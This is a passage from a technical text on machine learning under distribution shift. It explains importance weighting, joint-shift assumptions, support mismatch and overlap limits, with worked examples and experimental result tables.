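Earlier work had shown that closeness and a good common predictor are together sufficient. The test error of any predictor then differs from its training error by at most the distance plus the combined error of the best common predictor, so even unweighted training succeeds. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either premise. For any learner and any sample sizes, there is a problem that satisfies covariate shift and one of the other premises, yet on which the learner has an error of at least 1/2, no better than random guessing, with probability at least 1/2.

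The proof for close distributions uses a row of evenly spaced points. Training inputs fall only on the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and test inputs fall only on the even-numbered ones. With a fine enough spacing, every interval contains nearly the same share of the training and test inputs, so the distributions are very close for a model that predicts one label below a threshold and the other above it. The even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Either way, covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both distributions, and the learner sees the same data. A predictor with test error e in one case has test error 1 − e in the other, so no learner can do well in both.

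Coverage fails in this construction, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the phenomenon persists when coverage is restored by giving the missing points a tiny training probability. A learner would then eventually see labels for the even points, but no fixed sample size would be enough for every such problem. Photographs and patient records pose a similar difficulty, since the same one almost never appears in both the training and test samples. Assuming covariate shift helps there only if labels at one input constrain the labels at others. The guarantees for well-specified models assume such a constraint by requiring one formula to hold at all inputs, so the theorems do not apply to them.

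Weighting can make predictions worse when its assumptions are wrong. Ben-David and colleagues show this with two problems that give the learner identical data. In a numerical version, the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The model must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies 10% of training examples. All test inputs lie above 0.9, so the weights are 10 there and 0 elsewhere, and weighted training moves the threshold to 1.

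| Labels of test inputs | Test error, unweighted | Test error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 100% | 0% |
| 0, changed since training | 0% | 100% |

These worst cases don't mean that adaptation usually fails, and they leave a role for unlabelled data. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and the labelled training set doesn't need to be larger than in ordinary learning.

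### Factorisable joint shift

One way to allow both inputs and labels to change is to assume that the weight is a product of a function of x and a function of y:

w(x, y) = a(x) b(y)

This is factorisable joint shift. It reduces to covariate shift when b is constant and to label shift when a is constant. He et al. proposed it, along with a method called joint importance aligning for estimating the weights from unlabelled test inputs. The method seemed to remove the need to choose between the two assumptions beforehand.

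Tasche showed that the unlabelled inputs don't determine the factors without further assumptions, and recommended caution with the method. In the screening example, the training odds of disease are 4 after a positive result and 1/4 after a negative one, a ratio of 16. Multiplying the joint probabilities by a(x) b(y) changes both odds but keeps their ratio at 16. Many test distributions have this ratio and 68% positive results, including the two in the previous table.

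| Share with the disease | P(y = 1 given x = 0) | P(y = 1 given x = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 60.8% (covariate shift) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 80% (label shift) | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Any other share strictly between 0 and 100% is possible too. But the assumption greatly reduces what remains unknown. Tasche expresses the whole joint distribution in terms of the training distribution, the test inputs and the test class proportions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) summarises a result on the existence and uniqueness of the solution for two classes. So if a hospital knows from other records what share of its patients have the disease, it can calculate the rest. If it doesn't, it can estimate the share from a random sample of 100 labelled test cases, with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

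### Sparse joint shift

Another assumption is sparse joint shift, in which the joint distribution of the label y and a few inputs x_S changes, but the distribution of the remaining inputs given these, p(x_R | x_S, y), is the same in training and test. The weight then depends only on x_S and y. If x_S is empty, this is ordinary label shift.

Add a second screening result z to the example, and suppose that z matches the disease 90% of the time, whatever x is. If only x and y have changed, the share of patients with z = 1 among those with x = 0 must be

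0.1 + 0.8 · p_te(y = 1 | x = 0)

A share of 26% implies a probability of disease of 0.2, and a share of 50% implies 0.5. This is the same calculation that black-box shift estimation makes from a confusion matrix, done separately for each value of x. Unlabelled patients are now enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The method needs inputs that are stable and informative. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) considers two candidate test distributions that have the same input distribution but may differ in which inputs changed. The two candidates must be identical if the remaining inputs still provide enough information to separate the classes once the inputs in both changed sets are known. When x is the only input, no inputs remain, so the condition fails.

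Unlabelled data also fail to identify the answer if one of the candidates lets every input change. Suppose 50% of test patients with x = 0 have z = 1. If z is stable given x and y, half of all test patients with x = 0 are ill. But if covariate shift affects both x and z, the probabilities of disease from the training data still apply. For patients with x = 0, these are 69% if z = 1 and 3% if z = 0, so 36% are ill. Unlabelled data therefore identify the answer only after someone has ruled out widespread change, which requires knowing how the data arose.

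### Shared causal mechanisms

Causal mechanism transfer, which Lu and colleagues describe for regression, assumes that all the distributions share one process for generating data. Each pair (x, y) comes from a list of hidden, statistically independent quantities s through a smooth invertible function F:

(x, y) = F(s)

The distribution of s can differ between hospitals or periods, but F must stay the same. In a medical example, F would describe how a disease works, and s would include differences in lifestyle between regions. Even a simple change in s can change p(x), p(y) and p(y | x) at once.

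The method needs labelled data from at least two training distributions and a small labelled test-domain sample. It works as follows.

1. Estimate F from the training distributions. A classifier learns to tell whether an example belongs with a given distribution, using a score that is a sum of one term per hidden quantity. This encourages the network to separate the independent quantities.
2. Apply the inverse of F to each labelled test example to recover its hidden quantities.
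3. Combine the hidden quantities in every possible way across examples.
4. Apply F to the combinations and train a predictor on the resulting synthetic examples.

For example, let x = s₁ and y = 2x + s₂. The labelled test examples (1, 2.5) and (3, 5) have hidden quantities (1, 0.5) and (3, −1). Exchanging the values of s₂ gives the new examples (1, 1) and (3, 6.5), so two examples become four. With D variables, counting the label, n examples produce n^D combinations. Ten examples with three variables produce 1,000, though these 1,000 contain much less information than 1,000 independent examples.

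Unlike importance weighting, this approach uses the training data only to learn F and takes everything else from the labelled test sample. Lu and colleagues report a theorem that the average loss over all combinations has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of the test risk if the estimate of F is exact. In practice, estimates of F have errors that affect every synthetic example. The assumption that F stays the same also excludes some of the changes that make joint shift difficult. For example, F changes if a hospital adopts a new treatment that alters the course of the disease.

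### A small labelled test-domain sample

Labelled test examples are draws from p_te(x, y), so they give direct information about the labelling ratio. Very few of them may be enough to choose between a few candidate explanations. In the screening example, if we found out the true condition of 20 test patients with negative results, we would expect 4 to be ill under covariate shift and 10 under label shift. A rule that chooses label shift when at least seven are ill would be wrong less than 9% of the time in either case. Estimating a joint weight for images or long records, with no assumption about the shift, requires much more information.

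Sometimes even a small set with a label for each example is hard to get. A security firm may have confirmed examples of attacks but only unlabelled records of other traffic, some of which are attacks too. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-weighted Positive-unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation*, show that such data are enough to estimate joint weights, provided both the training and test distributions supply some positive and some unlabelled examples. As with the two batches of email described earlier, a subtraction makes up for the missing labels. If π is the share of positives in the unlabelled data, the loss on negatives, multiplied by their share, is

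(average loss on unlabelled data, treated as negative) − π · (average loss on positives, treated as negative)

Kumagai and colleagues report that the method outperformed various existing ones on seven real-world data sets.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (September 2026) covers positive-unlabelled data as the case in which one of its two batches is all positive. Its method estimates the relative weight by least squares and trains the classifier on a combination of the weighted training loss and the loss on the test batches, so the classifier also learns directly from the small test sample.

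The experiments used two training batches of 2,500 examples and two test batches of 50 to 150. The image data had two artificial shifts, one that changed which inputs occurred and one that changed p(y | x). The diabetes data had a natural shift, with training on white non-Hispanic survey respondents and testing on other groups. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Pooled" means the same combination of losses with every weight equal to 1.

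| Data and shift | Test batches only | Training batches only | Pooled | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, inputs | 74.2 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| MNIST, labelling | 73.3 | 54.1 | 69.2 | 72.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, inputs | 95.3 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 96.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, labelling | 89.3 | 72.8 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10, inputs | 69.3 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10, labelling | 68.6 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
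| Diabetes | 63.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

Weighting beat training on the test batches alone by 3.4 points on average, but most of that gain came from two rows, CIFAR-10 with changed inputs and diabetes. In both, training on the training batches alone did about as well as weighting, so there was little shift to correct. When p(y | x) changed, training on the test batches alone beat weighting on two of the three image sets. The comparison with pooling isolates the effect of the weights, which added 0.7 points on average and 2.9 at most.

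In a second experiment, the test examples had accurate individual labels, with 10 to 100 examples per class. The weighted method beat training on these examples alone by 2.5 points on average and pooling by only 0.3. Every method also had two more batches of 100 test-domain examples each for validation. In practice, one could train on some of these, which would probably help the test-only baseline most.

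Dynamic weighting shows much larger gains over training on the small sample alone. On Fashion-MNIST, with half of the classes cut to a hundredth the size of the others, Fang and colleagues reached 74.2% with both the original version and the accelerated kernel version, compared with 65.6% for training on only the 100 labelled test-domain images. But a network trained from scratch on 100 images is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline is a network trained on the large set, then fine-tuned on the small one. In the label-noise experiment by Ren and colleagues, a version of this baseline came within 1.5 points of learned weights.

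### Which shifts occur in practice

Evidence suggests that covariate shift, which assumes that p(y | x) stays fixed, is a poor default assumption for tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), which introduced the WhyShift benchmarks, examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets and found that changes in p(y | x) were the most common. This is plausible because tables usually omit some causes of the outcome. For example, two people with the same age, education and occupation may earn different incomes in different states. Such changes may be less common for photographs, because the picture usually determines the label. Five data sets are too few to estimate how common these changes are in other fields.

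The bank-marketing data on which the risk bound by Enabe and Provasi failed point in the same direction, though less clearly.

A change in p(y | x) can also come from the data pipeline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people listen less, or because a failed database join replaces their activity counts with zeros. Suppose 5% of subscribers are truly inactive and 60% of them leave, compared with 10% of the others. If the join fails for a random half of the records, 52.5% of subscribers appear inactive, but only 15% of those leave. Importance weighting based on the recorded inputs would still apply the 60% rate to them, and so predict that 36% of all subscribers will leave, when the true figure is still 12.5%.

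In an October 2026 experiment, Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and estimated a classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of leavers the classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. The alternative, optimal transport, matches new records to old ones and keeps the old labels, which suits a recording fault. The table shows the mean absolute error of the estimated score over 30 draws.

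| What changed | Assume no change in score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording, by a failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well under the change it assumes but did worse than no correction under the other. When both changes occurred, neither method beat simply assuming that the score had not changed. The faults were simulated and this comparison used one data set, so the error sizes may not carry over to other systems. Leest and colleagues propose recording which joins and updates failed, reproducing those faults in labelled reference data, and then weighting for the change in population. Separating the two causes generally improved the estimates across their experiments. Pipeline records can therefore supply some of the information that unlabelled inputs lack,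 without new labels.

Methods for joint shift have rarely been tested on changes like these. Lu et al. and Fang et al. tested dynamic weighting with random label noise and altered class proportions. Random label noise is a favourable case because the wrong labels it produces tend to have high losses.

A real change in labelling can be systematic. Suppose users wanted 90% of newsletters in the training period but want only 10% now. The correct weights are 0.11 for newsletters labelled "wanted" and 9 for those labelled "unwanted". A filter that has learned the old preferences has a low loss both on the "wanted" newsletters and on ordinary mail whose labels are still right, so weights based on loss values alone can't separate the two groups. If users had wanted every newsletter in the training period, the training data would contain no unwanted newsletters, so coverage would fail and no choice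 of weights could correct the filter.

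## Test data outside the training support

Importance weighting only rebalances the examples in a training set, so it cannot supply kinds of examples that the set lacks. Fang and colleagues (2023) argue that such gaps have become common because of biases in data collection. They distinguish four relations between the training and test supports, which the car's image classifier can illustrate.

| Relation | Training pictures | Pictures in use | Coverage |
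|---|---|---|---|
| Supports match | clear, rain | clear, rain | holds |
| Training support wider | clear, rain, snow | clear, rain | holds |
| Test support wider | clear, rain | clear, rain, snow | fails |
| Partial overlap | clear, rain | rain, snow | fails |

### Why the weighted loss is too low

Let α be the share of test cases that lie inside the training support. The test risk then has two parts:

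R(f) = α · E_te[ ℓ | covered ] + (1 − α) · E_te[ ℓ | uncovered ]

Wherever p_tr is positive, w · p_tr equals p_te, so the weighted loss E_tr[wℓ] is exactly the first part. Hence

E_tr[ wℓ ] = R(f) − (1 − α) · E_te[ ℓ | uncovered ] < R(f)

The inequality is strict for every predictor if the loss is always positive, as cross-entropy is for finite outputs. With the 0–1 loss, the two sides are equal if the predictor makes no mistakes on uncovered cases.

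Suppose 30% of test cases lie outside the training support and have an average loss of 2, while the rest have an average loss of 0.1. The test risk is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.67, but the weighted loss includes only the first term, 0.07. The true weights average 0.7 over the training distribution instead of the usual 1, because the training support covers only 70% of test cases. Estimators that force the average to 1, such as KLIEP, would raise the weighted loss only to 0.1.

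An average weight below 1 can mean that some test data lie outside the training support, but very thin coverage has the same effect in a finite sample, so the average is an unreliable warning. For example, if the training inputs come from N(0, 1) and the test inputs from N(3, 1), the training support covers all the test data. But about four in ten test cases typically lie beyond the largest of 1,000 training inputs, so the exact weights in such a sample usually average well below 1.

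Thin coverage and missing coverage need different remedies, and *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* warns against confusing them. Clipping can stabilise weights that are large but finite, but it can't help where there are no training data, because the labels there remain unknown. A ratio model will still produce a number for such inputs, but that number is an extrapolation. Treating thin coverage as missing coverage discards usable information.

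Even the covariate shift assumption loses its mathematical content outside the training support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves that changing the training distribution's p(y | x) to any value in a region where training inputs never fall leaves the distribution unchanged. Asking how much p(y | x) has changed there is therefore meaningless, and *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) concludes that nobody can rigorously measure such a change. A doctor may still have good causal reasons to expect the same relation between smoking and cancer in a new age group, but those reasons must come from outside the data.

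### Two examples with four squares

A predictor with a low weighted loss isn't always bad. Fang and colleagues show this with two problems on the two-by-two grid introduced earlier, where the training data cover the left two squares and the test data cover all four. In both problems, the top left square is red and the bottom left is blue. In the first problem, the right side matches the left. In the second, the colours on the right are reversed, which makes a checkerboard.

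The true weight is (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5 at every training point, so weighted and unweighted training have the same minimisers. The training data are also the same in both problems. If the classifier extends what it has learned in the simplest way, it draws a horizontal line across the whole grid. This line classifies every point correctly in the first problem. In the second, it misclassifies every point in the right half, so the accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

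Fang and colleagues tested this with 200 training points and four labelled test-domain points. The four were a random point from each left square and the centre of each right square. Dynamic weighting did well in the first problem, but in the second it did worse than training on the four labelled points alone. It uses those points only to choose weights, and the classifier cannot learn from the left-hand data, however it is weighted, that the colours are reversed on the right. Their own method worked in both problems, although the centre of a square is a particularly helpful point.

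### Generalised importance weighting

That method, generalised importance weighting, uses the training data for the covered part of the test distribution and the labelled test-domain sample for the rest. Its objective is

α · E_tr[ w_in(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) ] + (1 − α) · E_te[ ℓ(f(x), y) | uncovered ]

where w_in(x, y) = p_te(x, y | covered) / p_tr(x, y)

The weight w_in is the ratio of the covered part of the test distribution, normalised to have total probability 1, to the training distribution. Since w_in equals w/α, the first term is the ordinary weighted loss. The sum is the test risk, whether or not coverage holds. With full coverage, α is 1 and the method reduces to ordinary importance weighting.

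The formula in the 2023 paper uses w instead of w_in, which would count the covered share twice. In the numerical example, it would give 0.7 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.649 rather than 0.67. But the algorithm estimates w_in, because it compares the training data only with the covered part of the labelled sample.

1. Train a network briefly on the training set and record the hidden-layer features of every training example.
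2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to these features. This is an outlier detector that learns the region where the training data lie and scores how well a new point fits into it.
3. Score every labelled test-domain example. Those with high scores form the covered part and those with low scores the uncovered part. The covered share of the sample is the estimate of α.
4. For each training batch, use dynamic weighting to match the training losses to the losses in the covered part.
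5. Add the weighted training loss and the plain loss on a batch from the uncovered part, in the proportions α and 1 − α, and update the network.

With n training examples and n_v labelled test-domain examples, of which n_in are covered, the sample objective is

(n_in / n_v) · (1/n) Σ ŵ_i ℓ_i + (1/n_v) Σ_uncovered ℓ_j

The second term gives a few examples a lot of influence. If there are 20,000 training images and 20 labelled test-domain images, 12 of them uncovered, each uncovered image counts 2,500 times as much as a training image of average weight. This weighting is correct because the 12 images stand for 60% of the test distribution, but so few images may represent that 60% poorly.

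### Results on images

Fang and colleagues created support changes in three image collections. In the first, a network trained on the digits 0 to 3 to tell odd digits from even ones. The test set contained either all ten digits or only 2 to 9, and in the second case the supports overlap only partly. In the second collection, the network had to recognise all ten digits, which were red in training and equally often red, green or blue in testing. Both collections included two labelled test-domain images for each digit in the test set.

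The third task was to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad categories. The training set contained two of the five classes in each category. For large carnivores, for example, it had bears and leopards, while the test set also had lions, tigers and wolves. The labelled sample had ten images of each of the 100 classes.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five trials. "Fine-tuned" means trained on the large set and then on the labelled sample. "Alignment" is a domain adaptation method that pulls together the features of training and test examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. In the last three rows, 40% of the training labels were also wrong.

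| Task | Labelled sample only | Fine-tuned | Dynamic weighting | Alignment | Generalised weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, tested on 0–9 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Odd or even, tested on 2–9 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 90.9 |
| Coloured digits | 31.2 | 80.4 | 39.5 | 80.1 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR categories | 28.6 | 42.8 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 59.7 |
| Odd or even, 0–9, wrong labels | 78.9 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
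| Coloured digits, wrong labels | 31.2 | 57.1 | 39.0 | 80.3 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR categories, wrong labels | 29.2 | 39.5 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 45.5 |

Dynamic weighting scored 39.5% on coloured digits, about what a network would get if it recognised nearly every red digit and guessed the green and blue ones. Its convolution kernels also had most of their weight on the red channel, while generalised weighting learned to use all three colours.

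The gains are much smaller on CIFAR. Relative weights, which stay finite even where the training data don't cover the test data, reached 58.0% without training on any uncovered images, only 1.7 points below generalised weighting. A network trained on bears and leopards can probably recognise some tigers as large carnivores, so its decision boundary partly extends to them, as in the first four-square problem. Alignment did slightly better than generalised weighting, but did worse when the training labels were noisy.

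These experiments mainly show the value of training on labels from the uncovered region. In the tasks where the only change was a wider test support, the correct w_in is 1 for every training image, so the training images needed no reweighting. The baselines did not include a version with all training weights fixed at 1, which would have shown whether estimating the weights helped or hurt.

*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* does include such a control, and its weights added less than a point in the image tests where the support of the inputs changed. Its objective adds the weighted training loss to the loss on the test-domain sample, without splitting that sample into covered and uncovered cases. This gives uncovered cases too little influence, because they appear only in the test-domain loss. If the two losses count equally and the weights are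 exact, an uncovered region that makes up 30% of test cases gets about 18% of the total weight.

Fang and colleagues used a similar objective when they made half of the training classes rarer. To keep every labelled example of the rare classes, they skipped the split, used the whole labelled sample in both terms and set α to 0.5. Their results therefore don't show how well the outlier detector works when class proportions change. When the rare classes were a hundredth of the size of the others, accuracy was 91.5% on odd and even digits and 40.3% on CIFAR, compared with 84.5% and 36.6% for fine-tuning.

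### Errors in the split

The detector's scores formed two separate peaks in the tests without wrong labels or rare classes, so any threshold between the peaks gave the right split and the right α. For the first task, it put eight of the 20 labelled images in the covered part, matching the true share of 40%.

To test the effect of a wrong split, Fang and colleagues moved randomly chosen images to the wrong part. The table shows accuracy on odd and even digits when 20% of the training labels are wrong.

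| Share moved | Uncovered images treated as covered | Covered images treated as uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 10% | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| 30% | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| 50% | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| 70% | 86.8 | 93.6 |

Treating a covered image as uncovered does little harm, because the image still contributes its own loss to the objective. If an uncovered image is treated as covered, it affects only the weights, and the network never trains on its label. If this happened to every uncovered image, the method would be ordinary dynamic weighting. It is therefore safer to treat an example as uncovered when in doubt.

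The detector can also miss a gap because it uses only the inputs. If the training set contains newsletters but none labelled "unwanted", newsletters that users now reject still resemble the training inputs, so the detector puts them in the covered part. Fang and colleagues consider it very rare for the support to change in the labels alone. That seems plausible for photographs of objects, but less so for people's preferences.

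### Labels from the uncovered region

Generalised weighting needs labels from every important part of the uncovered region, and a small sample can easily miss one. If snow makes up 1% of driving, a random sample of 20 labelled pictures has an 82% chance of containing no snow. The sample needs about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of including at least one with snow. Fang and colleagues add that the sample must follow the test distribution exactly, and that using the same few uncovered examples for both training and validation can make the results look too good.

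Standard statistical tests don't solve the detection problem because, as Fang and colleagues point out, they detect whether two distributions differ, not whether their supports differ. Under distribution shift, the distributions are already known to differ. A finite training set can't show whether the supports differ either. If none of 20,000 training pictures shows snow, snowy pictures could still make up about 0.015% of the training distribution. The detector instead finds a lack of nearby training data, which is arguably more relevant to prediction than whether the training density is exactly zero.

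Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, make this idea of nearby data precise for classification problems in which p(y | x) is smooth and does not change. They consider a ball of radius r around each test input, with r measured as a fraction of the whole input space, and require that

P_tr(ball) ≥ C · r^κ · P_te(ball)

for some positive constant C. The smallest κ that works is called the transfer exponent. It is 0 when the weights are bounded, and larger values mean that training data are scarcer around some test inputs. If the test support extends beyond the training support, κ is infinite, because some balls contain test inputs but no training inputs. Training labels can then improve the constants in the worst-case error but hardly its rate, even if the learner knows both input distributions exactly. More training labels reduce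 the error on covered cases, but the error on the rest depends on labels from the test distribution.

The exponent κ can also be finite when the density ratio doesn't exist. If training inputs fill a square and test inputs lie on a line through it, the line has zero probability in training, so the weights are undefined. But κ is only 1, and training labels near the line are still useful.

### Working without those labels

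If no labels from the uncovered region are available, a method can still avoid false confidence. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give weights to both training and test inputs:

training weight: min( p_te(x) / p_tr(x), C )

test weight: min( C · p_tr(x) / p_te(x), 1 )

The training weight is the usual ratio of test density to training density, clipped at C. The test weight is the fraction of the test density at each input that remains after clipping. The weighted training and test densities are then equal at every x, even when neither support contains the other. With C = 10, a test input whose ratio is 40 gets a test weight of 0.25, and one outside the training support gets 0.

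The classifier then minimises the worst-case loss over all ways of labelling the test inputs that are consistent with the weighted training data. With the log loss, the result resembles logistic regression with its scores multiplied by the test weight. If the unscaled score gives a label a probability of 98% in a two-class problem, a test weight of 0.25 reduces this to 73%, and a test weight of 0 reduces it to 50%. Scaling doesn't change which label has the highest score, so it makes predictions less confident but doesn't correct wrong ones. On the reversed squares, the classifier would at least give no colour a high probability.

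A second option is to report a range for the test risk. Suppose the error rate is 10% on covered cases and 30% of test cases are uncovered. The overall error rate is then between 7% and 37%. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that the average outcome changes only gradually with the input. The paper estimates the value of a new decision rule from records collected under an old one, but the same reasoning applies to error rates. If the error rate changes by at most 0.4 per unit of distance, and every uncovered case is half a unit from covered cases with an error rate of 10%, the uncovered error rate is at most 30% and the overall rate is between 7% and 16%. This narrower range depends mostly on the assumed limit on the rate of change, which covered data can't confirm. To hold on the right-hand squares of the checkerboard,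 the limit would have to allow for a very abrupt change.

### Overlap with many inputs

Recording more inputs for each case tends to make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, as with the street survey that records mobility, but the training and test data can then differ in more ways. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes this tension in causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people with similar records.

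Strict overlap requires the probability of treatment to stay between η and 1 − η for every possible record. If training and test batches are the same size and "treatment" means belonging to the test batch, setting η = 0.1 keeps every weight between 1/9 and 9. Strict overlap is stronger than coverage. Two normal distributions with different means cover each other but never satisfy strict overlap, because the ratio of their densities is unbounded. Many guarantees for weighted training still assume something close to strict overlap, since they need an upper limit on the weights.

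A one-sided version of their main theorem shows how demanding such a limit is. If no weight exceeds M, then E_tr[w²] = E_te[w] ≤ M. Let μ_tr and μ_te be the mean inputs, and let a be any direction of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

a · (μ_te − μ_tr) = E_tr[ (w − 1) a · (x − μ_tr) ] ≤ σ √(M − 1)

where σ is the largest standard deviation of the training inputs in any direction. This limits the total distance between the means, however many inputs there are. With d inputs, the average difference per input is therefore at most σ √((M − 1)/d). For independent inputs with unit variance and M = 10, that is 0.3 standard deviations with 100 inputs and 0.03 with 10,000. The restriction is weaker for strongly correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels, because σ can then grow with d.

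Strict overlap also limits how accurately any classifier can tell the two batches apart. With η = 0.1, its accuracy cannot exceed 90%, no matter how many inputs it uses. In practice, accuracy often rises as inputs are added. If 1,000 independent normal inputs each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the best classifier is right 94% of the time, which is above the 90% limit, so strict overlap with η = 0.1 does not hold.

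Overlap in many dimensions is more plausible if the shift depends on only a few of them. If two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, overlap in age is enough, however many variables the records contain. Otherwise, researchers often drop the cases without overlap, but this changes the population the results describe and can discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases that satisfy strict overlap is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If a classifier separates the batches with 99% accuracy, at most 10% of the cases remain at η = 0.1.

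Long sequences, such as the recorded actions of a software agent, have the same problem, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* points out that mean squared weights multiply across independent steps, as they do across independent inputs, so a harmless mean squared weight of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 after 100 steps. Gaps in coverage also accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of being one that the training process could never take, 63% of 100-step sequences contain at least one such step.
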